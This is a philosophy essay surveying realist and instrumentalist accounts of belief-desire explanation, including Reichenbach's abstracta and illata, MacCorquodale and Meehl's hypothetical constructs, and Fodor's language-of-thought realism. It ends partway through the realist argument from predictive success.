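# Realism and instrumentalism about beliefs and desires

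## What is at issue when we explain action by beliefs and desires

In the philosophy of mind, realism and instrumentalism are rival accounts of what people are talking about when they explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman leaves the house on a dry morning carrying an umbrella, and her neighbour says that she took it because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Realists think the neighbour has named two states inside her that together caused her to take it. Instrumentalists think he has applied a method for predicting what people do, and that his remark can be correct even if no separate state inside her is the belief that it will rain. Both sides can agree that such remarks are useful, but they disagree about why, and about what the words "belief" and "desire" stand for.

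### Folk psychology and its vocabulary

Philosophers call the neighbour's practice folk psychology, the everyday explanation and prediction of what people do in terms of their beliefs, desires and similar states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists several other names, including "belief-desire psychology" and "the person theory of humans". The neighbour was explaining something that had already happened, but the same reasoning can also predict what someone will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the case of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party. Anyone who knows this can guess that he will stay away, without knowing anything about his nervous system.

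Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, treated prediction as central to folk psychology. People also use folk psychology to sympathise with one another and to organise their memories, but he thought they could do neither without being able to anticipate what others will do. But Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, cites work by Bertram Malle and colleagues suggesting that people give reasons mainly to justify conduct. He still thinks that a detective who tricks a suspect into giving himself away must be predicting what the suspect will do from what the suspect believes, and it is hard to see how else the trick could work so often.

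Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are what philosophers call propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard wording as "S A that P", where S stands for a person, A for an attitude and P for a proposition. In the umbrella case, S is the woman, A is believing, and P is that it will rain. She could instead have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as hoping or fearing that it will rain, or she could believe a different proposition. The that-clause gives the content of the attitude, which is what the belief or hope is about.

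An ascription is a statement that some system has a certain belief or desire. Some ascriptions, such as "She wanted to stay dry", have no explicit that-clause. Philosophers who count this one as reporting a propositional attitude read it as saying that she wanted it to be the case that she stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* describes such rewritings as controversial, but the dispute between realists and instrumentalists does not depend on them.

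"Belief" implies less here than it does in ordinary English. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. It implies neither doubt nor faith, and it does not require a conscious thought at the time. Most adults believe that they have heads but go for weeks without thinking about it. The woman need not have consciously thought at the door that rain was coming. Introspection is therefore of limited help, since philosophers also want to know what her believing consists in when she isn't thinking about the weather.

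A belief also does not lead to an act on its own. Someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet leaves the umbrella at home, and so does someone who wants to stay dry but knows that the umbrella leaks. The same act also fits different pairs of attitudes. She may be taking the umbrella because she expects fierce sun and wants shade, or because she borrowed it and means to return it. The neighbour has to ascribe a belief and a desire together, while assuming other attitudes that he does not mention, and he can check his guess only against the rest of what she says and does.

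### Truth, inner states and causes

The neighbour's sentence consists of two ascriptions joined by a "because", and philosophers who argue about its standing are often arguing about three different things:

- whether the ascriptions are true, that is, whether she did believe that it would rain and did want to stay dry;
- whether a separate state inside her answers to each true ascription;
- whether those states caused her to take the umbrella.

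On a familiar picture of the mind, the answer to all three questions is yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for several days, and then tells their daughter about it while watching a video about molluscs with her. It seems natural to say that Kai stored a representation of the fact, that the video called it up, and that it then helped to cause the remark. On the same picture, the woman who heard the forecast at breakfast kept a record of it in memory, and at the door that record combined with her desire to stay dry and caused her to reach for the umbrella stand.

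One can, though, accept that the ascriptions are true and reject everything else. Suppose she has also brought in the washing and moved a picnic indoors. Asked about the afternoon, she would say "rain", and a dry evening would surprise her. One can hold that her believing it will rain *is* this whole pattern of acting and reacting, and that the pattern makes the ascription true. No single state in her head need be the belief, just as no single Canadian need be the average Canadian. If there is no such state, it cannot have moved her arm. Her nerves and muscles moved it, and they may not be organised into parts that correspond to the parts of the neighbour's sentence.

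The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this answer with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Even though nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems right to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. The example shows that people would ascribe beliefs to Rudolfo without knowing what is inside him, but not that his inner states are irrelevant. People called things "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemical structure, and many philosophers think that the structure determined all along what counted as water. A realist can likewise say that we would assume Rudolfo had the right inner states, and would stop ascribing beliefs to him if he turned out not to.

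The word "separate" also matters, because some philosophers think that the mind represents the world less as a list of sentences than as a map. If a cartographer moves a mountain north, its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to the oasis change too, without separate corrections. If the woman's view of the day ahead is like a map, a single structure represents the coming rain, the wet pavements and the spoiled picnic, and no separate part of it is the belief that it will rain. She would still have inner representations that cause her behaviour, but the neighbour's ascriptions would not match them one to one.

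Having a belief is also different from acting on it. Suppose she expects rain and wants to stay dry, but picks up the umbrella out of habit, as she does every morning. The neighbour is right about her belief and desire but wrong that she picks up the umbrella because of them. When he says "because", he must therefore be claiming more than that she has the belief and desire, and philosophers disagree about whether he is making a claim about causes.

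### Realism and instrumentalism, in science and about beliefs

The terms "realism" and "instrumentalism" come from the philosophy of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* illustrates the dispute with Cardinal Bellarmine, who would accept Copernicus's system as a useful instrument that fitted the appearances, and Galileo, who held that the planets really do orbit the sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides realism into three commitments: that the world scientists investigate exists independently of anyone's mind, that claims about unobservable things such as protons are literally true or false, and that the best theories give us knowledge of those things. The best-known argument for realism is Hilary Putnam's, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Traditional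 instrumentalists hold that a theory is a tool for predicting what people can observe, and that a sentence about electrons, taken literally, is neither true nor false. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, from 1980, is more moderate. He reads such sentences literally but sees no need to believe more than what the theory implies about observable things.

Experiments sometimes change the course of these disputes. In the late nineteenth century, several eminent physicists doubted that atoms were more than a convenience. Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles suspended in a fluid, later persuaded most physicists that atoms exist.

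Applying the contrast to beliefs requires thinking of folk psychology as something like a theory that posits them. Wilfrid Sellars gave this idea its classic form in 1956, in a fable about a community whose members understand one another without any notion of inner thoughts. One of them, Jones, then proposes that people have inner episodes, modelled on speech, that can explain what they do. Realists about beliefs take Jones's proposal at face value and hold that beliefs are inner states that have content and cause behaviour. Instrumentalists about beliefs hold that ascriptions are tools of prediction and can be correct without matching separate inner states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Peter Langland-Hassan's terms to describe folk psychology as having "heavy-duty" commitments about what exists on the realist reading and only "light-duty" ones on the instrumentalist reading.

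The parallel with science is loose in places. A person can be an instrumentalist about beliefs and accept everything that physicists say about electrons. Dennett set aside the question of whether electrons or centres of gravity are ultimately real, and asked only whether beliefs are as real as they are. The older instrumentalists about science refused to call sentences about electrons true, whereas many instrumentalists about beliefs say it is true that the woman believed it would rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their view soft instrumentalism and compares beliefs with the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but we still say something true about a country's location when we say it is on the equator. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist in any sense and keep talking about them because it is useful.

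For this reason, "instrumentalist" is an awkward name for the soft view, and Dennett preferred to call his position mild realism. He complained that philosophers thought beliefs had to be either "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees".

### What depends on the answer

If realists are right, the neighbour has given a rough causal explanation, and psychologists can hope to fill in the details by finding the states he named. Instrumentalists hold that he has described a regularity in the woman's conduct. On their view, the mechanism behind it is left to cognitive science to explain, and that explanation may not refer to beliefs and desires.

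Moral and legal judgements also rely on ascriptions of belief and desire. If a woman walks off with a stranger's umbrella, whether she has stolen it or made a mistake depends on whether she believed it was hers. Dennett and Donald Davidson both accepted that two incompatible sets of ascriptions may sometimes fit a person's behaviour equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. If two such sets differed over whether the woman believed the umbrella was hers, there would be no truth about this for a jury to discover.

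The answer also affects whether we can attribute beliefs and desires to machines. Dennett accepted that a sophisticated chess program would have beliefs, provided its moves were very hard to predict from its programming and fairly easy to predict by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. A realist would first want to know what goes on inside the program.

### The main positions

Jerry Fodor answers yes to all three questions about the umbrella. He holds that thinking operates on inner symbols with a sentence-like structure, a hypothesis he calls the language of thought, and that to believe something is to have such a symbol playing the right part in one's mental life. Dennett called this "industrial-strength" realism. Dennett's own strategy, the intentional stance, is to predict a system by treating it as a rational agent. On his view, ascriptions of beliefs and desires made this way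 can be true even if there is no separate inner state for each. Dennett and Davidson are both interpretivists, who hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and feel in the ways typical of that belief, whatever inner structure underlies those dispositions.

Paul Churchland, an eliminativist, denies that beliefs exist. He expects neuroscientists to discard them as chemists discarded phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things. If he is right, ascriptions of belief were never literally true. Fictionalists also doubt or deny that the beliefs people ascribe exist, but they see value in the practice and liken it to storytelling.

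Krzysztof Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) has reopened the subject, which Zawidzki describes as dormant since the 1990s. Posłajko distinguishes whether beliefs exist from whether they are real. He thinks little is required for a category to exist, because even an arbitrary collection of things counts as one. He reserves "real" for categories that belong in our best science, and he doubts that belief is one of them, partly because cognitive psychologists seem to use the word for several different mechanisms. Zawidzki replies that money is in much the same position. What counts as a given sum depends on the beliefs and preferences of the people who trade with it, but economists still make successful predictions about money.

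## Reichenbach's concreta, abstracta and illata

Philosophers have long asked whether money, the state, the spirit of a nation and a person's character are real. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) called such things abstracta. He distinguished them from concreta, which we can observe directly, and from illata, which we can only infer. Dennett later borrowed two of these terms when he called beliefs abstracta.

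Concreta are things such as houses, trees and tables. Reichenbach also counted as concreta things that we could observe but happen not to, such as other continents and machines behind closed doors.

### Abstracta and the formula of reduction

Suppose someone says that a state is waging war. Reichenbach held that we can replace this statement with many statements about soldiers shooting and dying, people working in armament factories and others writing in offices, and that the replacement leaves nothing out. He called this relation reduction.

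Often the same abstract statement can be true in several ways. His example is good weather, which may consist of a clear sky and calm air, or of a partly clouded sky and a fresh wind. He therefore wrote the general case as a set of alternatives:

a ≡ [c₁ · c₂ · … · cₘ] ∨ [cₘ₊₁ · … · cₙ] ∨ …

Here a is the abstract statement and each c is a concrete one. The dot means "and", the sign ∨ means "or", and ≡ means that the two sides are always true together or false together. For the weather, let a be "the weather is good", c₁ "the sky is clear", c₂ "the air is calm", c₃ "the sky is partly clouded" and c₄ "a fresh wind is blowing". With only the two alternatives he mentions, the formula becomes:

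a ≡ [c₁ · c₂] ∨ [c₃ · c₄]

On a clear, calm day the left bracket is true, so the weather is good. On a day of broken cloud and fresh wind the other bracket is true, so the weather is also good. On a clear day with a fresh wind neither bracket is true, so by this formula the weather is not good. Most people would disagree, and they would have to add a bracket for that case and for many more. Someone who hears only that the weather is good cannot infer that the sky is clear, but can infer that at least one bracket is true. Once we know which of the concrete statements are true, we also know whether the weather is good, because there is no further fact to find.

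Reichenbach agreed with medieval nominalists that talk of abstracta reduces to talk of concreta, but thought they were wrong to conclude that abstracta do not exist. Suppose a family owns a table, three chairs and a cupboard. One visitor says that the family's furniture exists. Another says that only the five pieces exist and that "the furniture" is a way of talking about them. The visitors agree about what is in the room, what it weighs and what it would sell for. They disagree only about how to use the word "exist", and Reichenbach thought this was a matter of convention that could be decided either way.

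People usually say that some abstracta exist, such as furniture, a regiment and a court of justice, but not others, such as the height of a mountain or left-handedness. They hesitate over whether the state exists. Reichenbach suspected that we grant existence to the abstracta that we deal with in practical life and have a noun for. A merchant may say that supply and demand exist, and an electrician may say the same of an electric charge.

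Under either convention, the furniture is in the same room as the chairs, not in a realm of its own like Plato's Ideas. We don't count it as a sixth item because, under the rules of counting, we can't add a thing to its own elements.

If beliefs were abstracta in this sense, the question of whether they exist would have no deep answer. Soft and hard instrumentalists could agree on every fact about people and differ only in wording.

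### Walls, birds and shadows

Reichenbach's main example of reduction is a wall, although a wall, unlike the state, is visible. To say that the wall is three metres high is to say that bricks, held together with mortar, are piled three metres high. He called the wall a complex and the bricks its internal elements. The wall is more than a sum of bricks, because scattering them over the ground destroys it even if every brick is undamaged. Destroying all the bricks also destroys the wall, but a careful builder could replace them one at a time and keep it standing. To allow for such replacements, the right-hand side of the formula has to list alternative sets of bricks, joined by "or".

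He contrasted this with birds flying in sunlight. The sun throws a shadow of each bird on the ground, and a horizontal beam of light throws another on an upright screen. From the two shadows an observer can work out where the bird is, and can pair every statement about its movements with one about the movements of the shadows. Unlike statements about the wall and its bricks, these paired statements have only a probable connection. A bird may leave no shadow because the screen is faulty, and something other than a bird may cast a bird-shaped shadow, so either statement can be true while the other is false. The bird also exists independently of its shadows, and it flies on when a cloud covers the sun. Reichenbach called this relation projection, and he called the shadows external elements of the bird.

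A bird consists of cells, though, and reduces to them as the wall reduces to its bricks. The same bird is therefore reducible to one set of things and connected only by probability to another.

In these examples we can see the birds as well as the shadows. Reichenbach then imagined people who can't, because they live inside a huge cube with walls of translucent cloth. Birds fly outside, and sunlight and mirrors cast two shadows of each one, on the ceiling and on a side wall. Nobody inside can see or hear a bird. But one inhabitant, whom Reichenbach calls Copernicus, notices that the shadows come in matching pairs and infers that a single thing outside causes each pair. A positivist (someone who holds that a statement means no more than the observations that would verify it) replies that talk of birds is only another way of talking about the dark spots.

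Pincock, in *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*, explains Reichenbach's answer through his theory of meaning, on which two sentences mean the same only if every possible observation would make them equally probable. The matching shadows make it very probable that there are birds, because it would be a strange coincidence if nothing connected the shadows. So Copernicus's sentence has meaning beyond any list of facts about the spots, which Reichenbach called surplus meaning. Neuber (2021), in *Reichenbach*, sets out a related argument about prediction. Scientists can derive new predictions from a statement about the physical world without end, but the observations they have made are always finite, so they can never write out a list of observations equivalent to the statement.

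The weak point of the argument is the word "probable". Reichenbach held that a probability is a relative frequency, such as the share of smokers in a population who fall ill. Ernest Nagel objected that nobody in the cube can count how often shadows like these go with birds outside, because nobody has ever been outside. He wrote that universes "are not so plentiful as blackberries". Herbert Feigl made much the same objection. Neuber thinks it succeeds, but he also reports Elliott Sober's way of rescuing part of the argument. Sober compares how probable the matching shadows would be with and without a common cause. They would be more probable with one, which is some evidence for the birds. But this doesn't show that there probably are birds, because that also depends on how plausible birds were to begin with.

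According to Neuber, by 1944 Reichenbach had come to regard realism about unobserved things as one of several equivalent descriptions of the world, and the choice among them as a convention. That makes his distinction between abstracta and illata harder to maintain, because in 1938 he had said that the existence of abstracta was a matter of convention but the existence of illata was not.

### Illata and the quarrel about atoms

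Reichenbach used the word "illata", from the Latin for "infer", for things such as atoms, radio waves, electricity and many invisible gases. Physical circumstances prevent us from observing these things directly, and we infer them with probability from concreta. They are to us what the birds are to the people in the cube, and they have an existence of their own.

Reichenbach illustrated the difference between illata and abstracta with a dispute between two physicists. Ernst Mach held that "atom" was only an abbreviation for observed relations between visible bodies. In Reichenbach's terms, Mach thought that atoms were abstracta and visible bodies their elements. Ludwig Boltzmann argued that atoms exist independently. He pointed out that astronomers had little visual evidence that the stars are enormous bodies at enormous distances, yet nobody accused them of inventing a world. The evidence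 for atoms had begun with regularities such as John Dalton's law of multiple proportions, which concerns the simple ratios in which elements combine. Later, physicists could see the tracks that single particles leave in the vapour of a cloud chamber. Reichenbach conceded that nobody sees an atom in these tracks as one sees a tennis ball, but he thought the tracks left no practical doubt that atoms exist.

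Mach and Boltzmann both used the word "atom" and knew many of the same facts, but they disagreed about whether it stood for an abstractum or an illatum. Peijnenburg (1999), in *Are There Mental Entities?*, concludes that the classification depends on the evidence and theory of the day, so scientists may later have to move a thing from one class to the other. If beliefs are like atoms in this respect, nobody can tell whether they are abstracta or illata by reflecting on the word "belief".

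Reichenbach said that we reach atoms by projection from concreta such as tables, yet a table consists of atoms and so reduces to them. He resolved this puzzle by separating the physical relation between the table and its atoms from the way we discover it. The table does reduce to its atoms, but we had to learn this by an inference that is only probable and could in principle be wrong. With the furniture there was nothing to discover, because we defined the word ourselves. He called an inference from a thing to its own elements an internal projection. Another example is the inference from a leaf to its cells, although cells, unlike atoms, can be seen with a microscope.

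Reichenbach thought that the threefold division results from our own situation in the world and that we should not infer from it any difference in how things exist. Our bodies are medium-sized, and our sense organs respond only to certain physical processes. Creatures with different eyes might see radio waves as we see light, and if we were small enough we might observe atoms. Much larger beings would see the whole planetary system at a glance, "as a celestial merry-go-round", whereas we have to put it together in thought. The table would consist of atoms whatever our size, but our size determines whether we start from the table and infer the atoms or start from the atoms and infer the table.

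### Anger, joy and the inside of a photoelectric cell

Reichenbach then applied the scheme to psychology, beginning with an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When light of a certain intensity falls on a photoelectric cell, a current of a certain strength flows out. Even the best microscope would not show what changes inside the cell when the light grows stronger, but an engineer can still describe the inner state exactly, as the state that goes with this light or with this current. When physicists later find that the state is a swarm of electrons moving through a crystal, they are describing the same state the engineer described.

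People are harder to describe than photoelectric cells, because the same stimulus can produce different inner processes. A juniper bush at nightfall may look like a bush to one walker and like a man to another. Psychologists therefore have to rely heavily on reactions, including what people tell them, and reactions can mislead. Reichenbach had watched many people look into a stereoscope, a device that fuses two flat pictures into one with depth. Some said they saw the depth when they were looking at only one of the pictures. He found that a sudden smile or cry of surprise was a better sign that someone had seen it.

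Reichenbach thought that the word "anger" means a certain inner physiological state, which we infer from behaviour. If a man raises his voice, springs from his chair and slams the door on his way out, this only makes it probable that he is angry. Behaviourists held instead that such behaviour is what we mean when we say he is angry. For Reichenbach, anger reduces to physiology, so if we knew everything that was going on in the man's body and nervous system, we would know whether he was angry. He admitted that the physiologists of his time could not describe such states nearly as precisely as psychologists could by observing stimuli and reactions.

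Feigl complained that we can count how often an inference to illata succeeds only if we have some independent access to them. His complaint has less force for inner states than for the birds outside the cube, because physiologists can look inside bodies, while nobody can leave the cube. As their methods improve, physiologists can check how often door-slamming goes with one inner state or another.

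Reichenbach also thought that the behaviourists ignored their best source of evidence, the person being studied. A card player with a poker face knows what he is hiding, and a hungry man can tell that he is hungry without measuring his saliva. But Reichenbach denied that people look inward and see their own sensations. Someone who looks down a railway line observes rails that appear to converge, and infers that he is having a visual sensation. On this account, even our own sensations are illata to us. Hunger is an exception. It counts as a concretum because we feel it directly, as we feel our legs move.

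Reichenbach classed the "higher" psychological objects, the ones that matter most in daily life, as abstracta built up of concreta and illata. His example was joy, whose elements are smiling and bodily feelings, such as feeling light, as if walking on air. Kant and others had argued that joy and love must belong to a special mental realm, since they last for a time but are nowhere in space. Reichenbach replied that we usually give abstracta no location as a matter of convention. We could say that a man's love extends all over his body, but we don't bother because all his other emotions would be in the same place, so their location would not help us tell them apart.

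It follows that something is an abstractum only relative to the things it reduces to. Anger, for example, reduces to processes in the nervous system but not to raised voices and slammed doors. A philosopher who calls beliefs abstracta has therefore said only that they reduce to something. If they reduce to behaviour, the behaviourists were right about belief, even if they were wrong about anger. If they reduce to brain states, beliefs consist of inner states, and a realist may have little to object to.

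### Peijnenburg's reading

The examples in Reichenbach's chapter on psychology are mostly emotions, sensations and character traits. Peijnenburg applies his account to beliefs and desires in detail. In her example, a man sees a car coming and jumps aside. The driver sees him jump and infers that he does not want to be hit and believes that jumping will save him. On her reading, such beliefs and desires are abstracta of a special kind, with what she calls a mixed nature. They are made up of concreta, such as the approaching car, the jump and bodily feelings, together with illata, such as the sensation of seeing the car.

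Peijnenburg complains that Dennett noticed this mixture but then split it up, losing what she considers the most interesting thing about beliefs and desires. In 1987 he wrote that our ordinary notions of belief and desire are pulled in two directions, and he recommended replacing them with two theories, an idealised one about rational agents and a mechanical one about what goes on inside them. She would prefer to let beliefs and desires vary by degrees. She suggests that politeness will probably never be more than a label for a cluster of responses, whereas research may one day show that aggressiveness depends on some chemical substance.

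Peijnenburg is right that Reichenbach counted inner states among the elements of the higher psychological objects, and a reader who knew the word "abstracta" only from Dennett could easily miss this. It is less clear that this makes the objects themselves mixed. A family's furniture is ultimately made of atoms, which are illata, but that does not make the furniture partly an illatum. She also describes beliefs and desires as examples of internal projection, but for Reichenbach internal projection is an inference from a thing to its elements, and on her account a belief is the thing that has the elements.

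A division into two theories does not have to conflict with Reichenbach. Builders study walls and chemists study brick, even though the walls are made of bricks. Dennett departs further from Reichenbach by allowing an ascription of belief to be correct even when it has no translation into statements about inner elements.

### Does calling beliefs abstracta lead to behaviourism?

If beliefs are abstracta in the strict sense, the formula of reduction holds for them. For the statement that the woman in the doorway believes it will rain, the right-hand side of the formula must then be a set of alternatives that is true exactly when she believes it.

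A behaviourist would fill the brackets with things she does, such as taking an umbrella. But a belief leads to an act only together with a desire, so the behaviourist must also include her desire to stay dry, and then translate that into behaviour too. That desire leads her to take the umbrella only if she believes that it will keep the rain off. Each translation brings in another belief or desire, and it is hard to see how the behaviourist could ever list behaviour alone.

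She may also do nothing, like the card player who keeps his knowledge to himself. A behaviourist can answer that she would have taken an umbrella if she had gone out. This helps, but the brackets then contain claims about what would have happened, which go beyond anything an observer has seen. Reichenbach would ask what state of her body made those claims true.

If the translation succeeded with behaviour alone, the result would be behaviourism, and Reichenbach's objection about anger would apply to it. But his formula doesn't restrict the brackets to behaviour. His higher psychological objects have inner processes among their elements, and a philosopher who puts brain states into the brackets can hold that beliefs are abstracta without being a behaviourist. On this view beliefs can still be causes, just as a wall can stop a car even though it reduces to its bricks.

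If we admit inner states, the formula needs a separate bracket for each kind of creature that could share the belief. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, may share many of our beliefs and have nothing like a human brain, so his inner states would need their own bracket. We would then have to explain what makes all these brackets alternatives for the same belief. In the case of the weather, it is presumably our own interests, because clear calm days and breezy ones both suit us. In the case of beliefs, a realist might say that the inner states in all the brackets play the same causal role. An instrumentalist might say only that the same ascription helps us predict all these creatures. The formula is compatible with both answers, so a strict reduction of beliefs would still leave much of the dispute between realists and instrumentalists open.

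### Parallel distinctions in Carnap and in psychology

Carnap drew a similar distinction in a 1956 paper on theoretical concepts. Feigl and Scriven (1956) published the paper in *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis* and noted in their synopsis that Carnap meant it to clarify the concepts of psychology. As Peijnenburg presents the distinction, an object has a pure disposition if an observable process affects it and it reacts observably to that process, and the disposition is nothing more than a certain combination of the two. The state that a theoretical term stands for can also be detected by testing for such reactions, but it isn't identical to the process and reaction, so a negative result counts against its presence without ruling it out. She adds that Carnap left scientists some freedom to treat a concept either way, depending on what proved useful.

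The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had made much the same distinction eight years earlier. They thought their colleagues were confusing intervening variables with hypothetical constructs, and they cited Reichenbach's abstracta and illata in explaining the difference. The electrical resistance of a wire is like an intervening variable, because to give its value is to say how much current a given voltage will produce. An electron is like a hypothetical construct, because physicists who speak of electrons claim that electrons exist.

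MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed three tests for distinguishing hypothetical constructs from intervening variables. First, statements that introduce a hypothetical construct use words that the observed facts do not define. Second, one cannot deduce the construct from the facts. If a gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics, then, with a few further assumptions, it follows that its pressure multiplied by its volume is constant. But nobody can deduce from that law that there are particles. Third, one can calculate the amount of an intervening variable simply by grouping terms in the equations for what one has measured, but this is not enough for a hypothetical construct. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less sure of this third test.

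MacCorquodale and Meehl's main example was "habit strength", a quantity in Clark Hull's theory of learning. Hull calculated it from four things that an experimenter can measure, including the number of rewards an animal has had and the delay before each one. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that one could group the terms of his equation in 15 different ways, and name the groups differently each time, without changing any prediction. If someone asks whether habit strength really exists, the only answer is that the equation holds. But a psychologist who adds that habit strength is a state of the animal's nervous system gives the term what they call, following Reichenbach, "surplus meaning". The theory could then be false even if every animal behaved as the equation predicts.

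The neighbour in the umbrella case faces the same choice. If he uses "she believes it will rain" only as a label for a regularity in her conduct, he is right as long as the regularity holds. If he means a state inside her that produces the regularity, he could be wrong even if all his predictions came true.

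## The realist case for beliefs as inner causes

Jerry Fodor thought that people who ascribe beliefs are talking about inner states, and that most of the time they are right. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), whose opening chapter Bermúdez (2006) reprints in *Philosophy of Psychology*, he asked what a scientific psychology would have to contain in order to vindicate folk psychology. He stipulated that it must posit states that meet three conditions:

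- they have content, so that a belief can be true or false and a desire can be fulfilled or frustrated;
- they have causal powers;
- the generalisations that people rely on in folk psychology are largely true of them.

Fodor had several kinds of causation in mind. In the umbrella case, the forecast causes the woman to believe that it will rain. That belief may cause another, that the pavements will be slippery. The belief about rain, together with her desire to stay dry, also causes her to take the umbrella. Because of the word "largely", folk psychology could be wrong about a good deal and still meet Fodor's standard.

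In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) point out that no science recognises comfortable chairs or Picasso prints, yet nobody doubts that these exist. They suggest, on Fodor's behalf, that scientific recognition matters for beliefs because we cite them in causal explanations of behaviour. If no science recognised such states, the explanations would be false, even if we went on ascribing beliefs. Similarly, we still call people phlegmatic, though we no longer think that phlegm makes them calm.

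### Beliefs as illata

In Reichenbach's terms, Fodor's beliefs are illata. The neighbour observes concreta, such as the umbrella and the woman's hand on it, and infers with some probability that she is in a state he can't see. Reichenbach thought of anger in the same way. The inference also resembles the one from paired shadows to birds. If the woman brings in the washing, moves the picnic indoors and answers "rain" when someone asks about the afternoon, a single belief that causes all three actions would explain why they occur together.

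Fodor used *A Midsummer Night's Dream* to show how much of folk psychology concerns things nobody observes. Hermia suspects that Demetrius has killed his rival Lysander. She assumes something like the generalisation that, other things being equal, a man would rather see his rival worse off. She can't be relying on a law that men kill their rivals, because most don't. Her generalisation doesn't mention behaviour, so to infer a murder she has to add assumptions about what Demetrius believes and what else he wants. The weather rule "red at night, sailor's delight", by contrast, goes straight from one observation to another. Fodor thought that Hermia's reasoning looks more like real science, because the most powerful generalisations we know of concern unobservable causes.

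If beliefs and desires are causes that act together, neither has a characteristic effect of its own. This would explain why behaviourists have such trouble translating either into statements about behaviour.

### How inner symbols could do the work of beliefs

Content and causal power are hard to combine in one state. A brain state moves an arm through its physical properties, and being about tomorrow's weather doesn't look like a physical property. Fodor's solution is the representational theory of mind, on which thinking is a computational process that transforms inner symbols.

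The theory begins with a single belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives an account of it that comes to this:

X believes that p if and only if X believes* some mental representation S, and S means that p.

The asterisk marks a relation between a person and a symbol S. Psychologists have yet to describe this relation in detail, but roughly, the person reasons from S, and S combines with desires to produce action. Philosophers picture this as having S in one's "belief box". During a drought, a farmer's desire box may contain a symbol that means it will rain, while his belief box does not. As Crane (1990) explains in *The Language of Thought*, philosophers who hold this view mean literally that a believer has a sentence with the right content written in the head. They often call the inner language Mentalese.

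In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the form of the symbols drives the processing. They describe a machine that writes "A" on its tape whenever "A&B" appears there. The machine can do this without any information about what "A" means, because "A" is physically a part of "A&B". They hold that the same is true of the brain, where symbols and their parts correspond to physical structures that cause behaviour.

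The last step is that processing of this kind can preserve meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an inference about Moby Dick. Suppose that a person's belief box contains two sentences of Mentalese, which we can write in capitals:

ALL WHALE MAMMAL

WHALE MOBY-DICK

The first means that whales are mammals, and the second that Moby Dick is a whale. Suppose also that the person's brain contains a mechanism that reacts whenever one string begins with ALL and another begins with the word that comes after ALL. It then writes the last word of the first string, followed by the last word of the other. Here the word after ALL is WHALE, and the second string begins with WHALE, so the mechanism writes:

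MAMMAL MOBY-DICK

The person now believes that Moby Dick is a mammal, and the two old beliefs caused the new one. The mechanism reacted only to the shapes of the words and would have done the same with tortoises and reptiles. But the result also makes sense given what the words mean. If MAMMAL applies to everything that WHALE applies to, and WHALE applies to Moby Dick, then MAMMAL must apply to Moby Dick. So the mechanism never leads from true beliefs to a false one. If the person had started with ALL WHALE FISH, the mechanism would have produced the false belief that Moby Dick is a fish, which is what someone who believes all whales are fish ought to conclude. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that everyday thinking need not preserve truth so strictly, and that other mechanisms might preserve plausibility instead.

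The theory doesn't cover every true ascription of belief. Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few had a symbol with that meaning in their heads before someone brought it up. Fodor therefore restricted the theory to beliefs that play a causal part in someone's thinking. He also allowed that a system can follow a rule without representing it, which gives him an answer to Dennett's case of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. These restrictions are sensible, but they mean that his theory doesn't treat many of the beliefs we ascribe to one another as inner causes.

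The theory also assumes that inner symbols have meanings. Horst (1996) argues in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* that calling them symbols can't explain why they do. Written words get their meanings from conventions, and only creatures that can already think have conventions. If Horst is right, Fodor needs another explanation of why WHALE means whales. The Moby Dick example would still show how a physical process can conform to the symbols' meanings once they have them.

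Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth raises a different doubt, about whether content makes any difference to what people do. Twin Earth has an exact double of everyone on Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ, not H₂O. When a woman on Earth thinks that water is wet, her thought is true if H₂O is wet, while her double's is true if XYZ is wet. Most philosophers conclude that the two thoughts differ in content, yet the two brains are alike and have the same causal powers. Fodor replied that psychologists should classify thoughts by what he called narrow content, a function that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives the conditions under which the thought is true. The two women's thoughts about water share the same function, which gives "H₂O is wet" on Earth and "XYZ is wet" on Twin Earth.

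Jones and colleagues object that a function of this kind is neither true nor false, so states classified by narrow content seem to fail Fodor's own first condition. A realist can answer that every actual thinker lives in a particular environment, so each woman's thought is true or false. But then the feature that makes it true or false isn't quite the feature psychologists would use to explain what she does.

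### The argument from success

Fodor's theory tells us how beliefs could be inner causes. To show that they are, realists often begin with how well folk psychology works:

1. People regularly predict one another correctly by ascribing beliefs and desires.
2. They do so by means of generalisations about unobserved states that interact to cause behaviour.
3. The best explanation of their success is that such states exist and behave roughly as the generalisations say.

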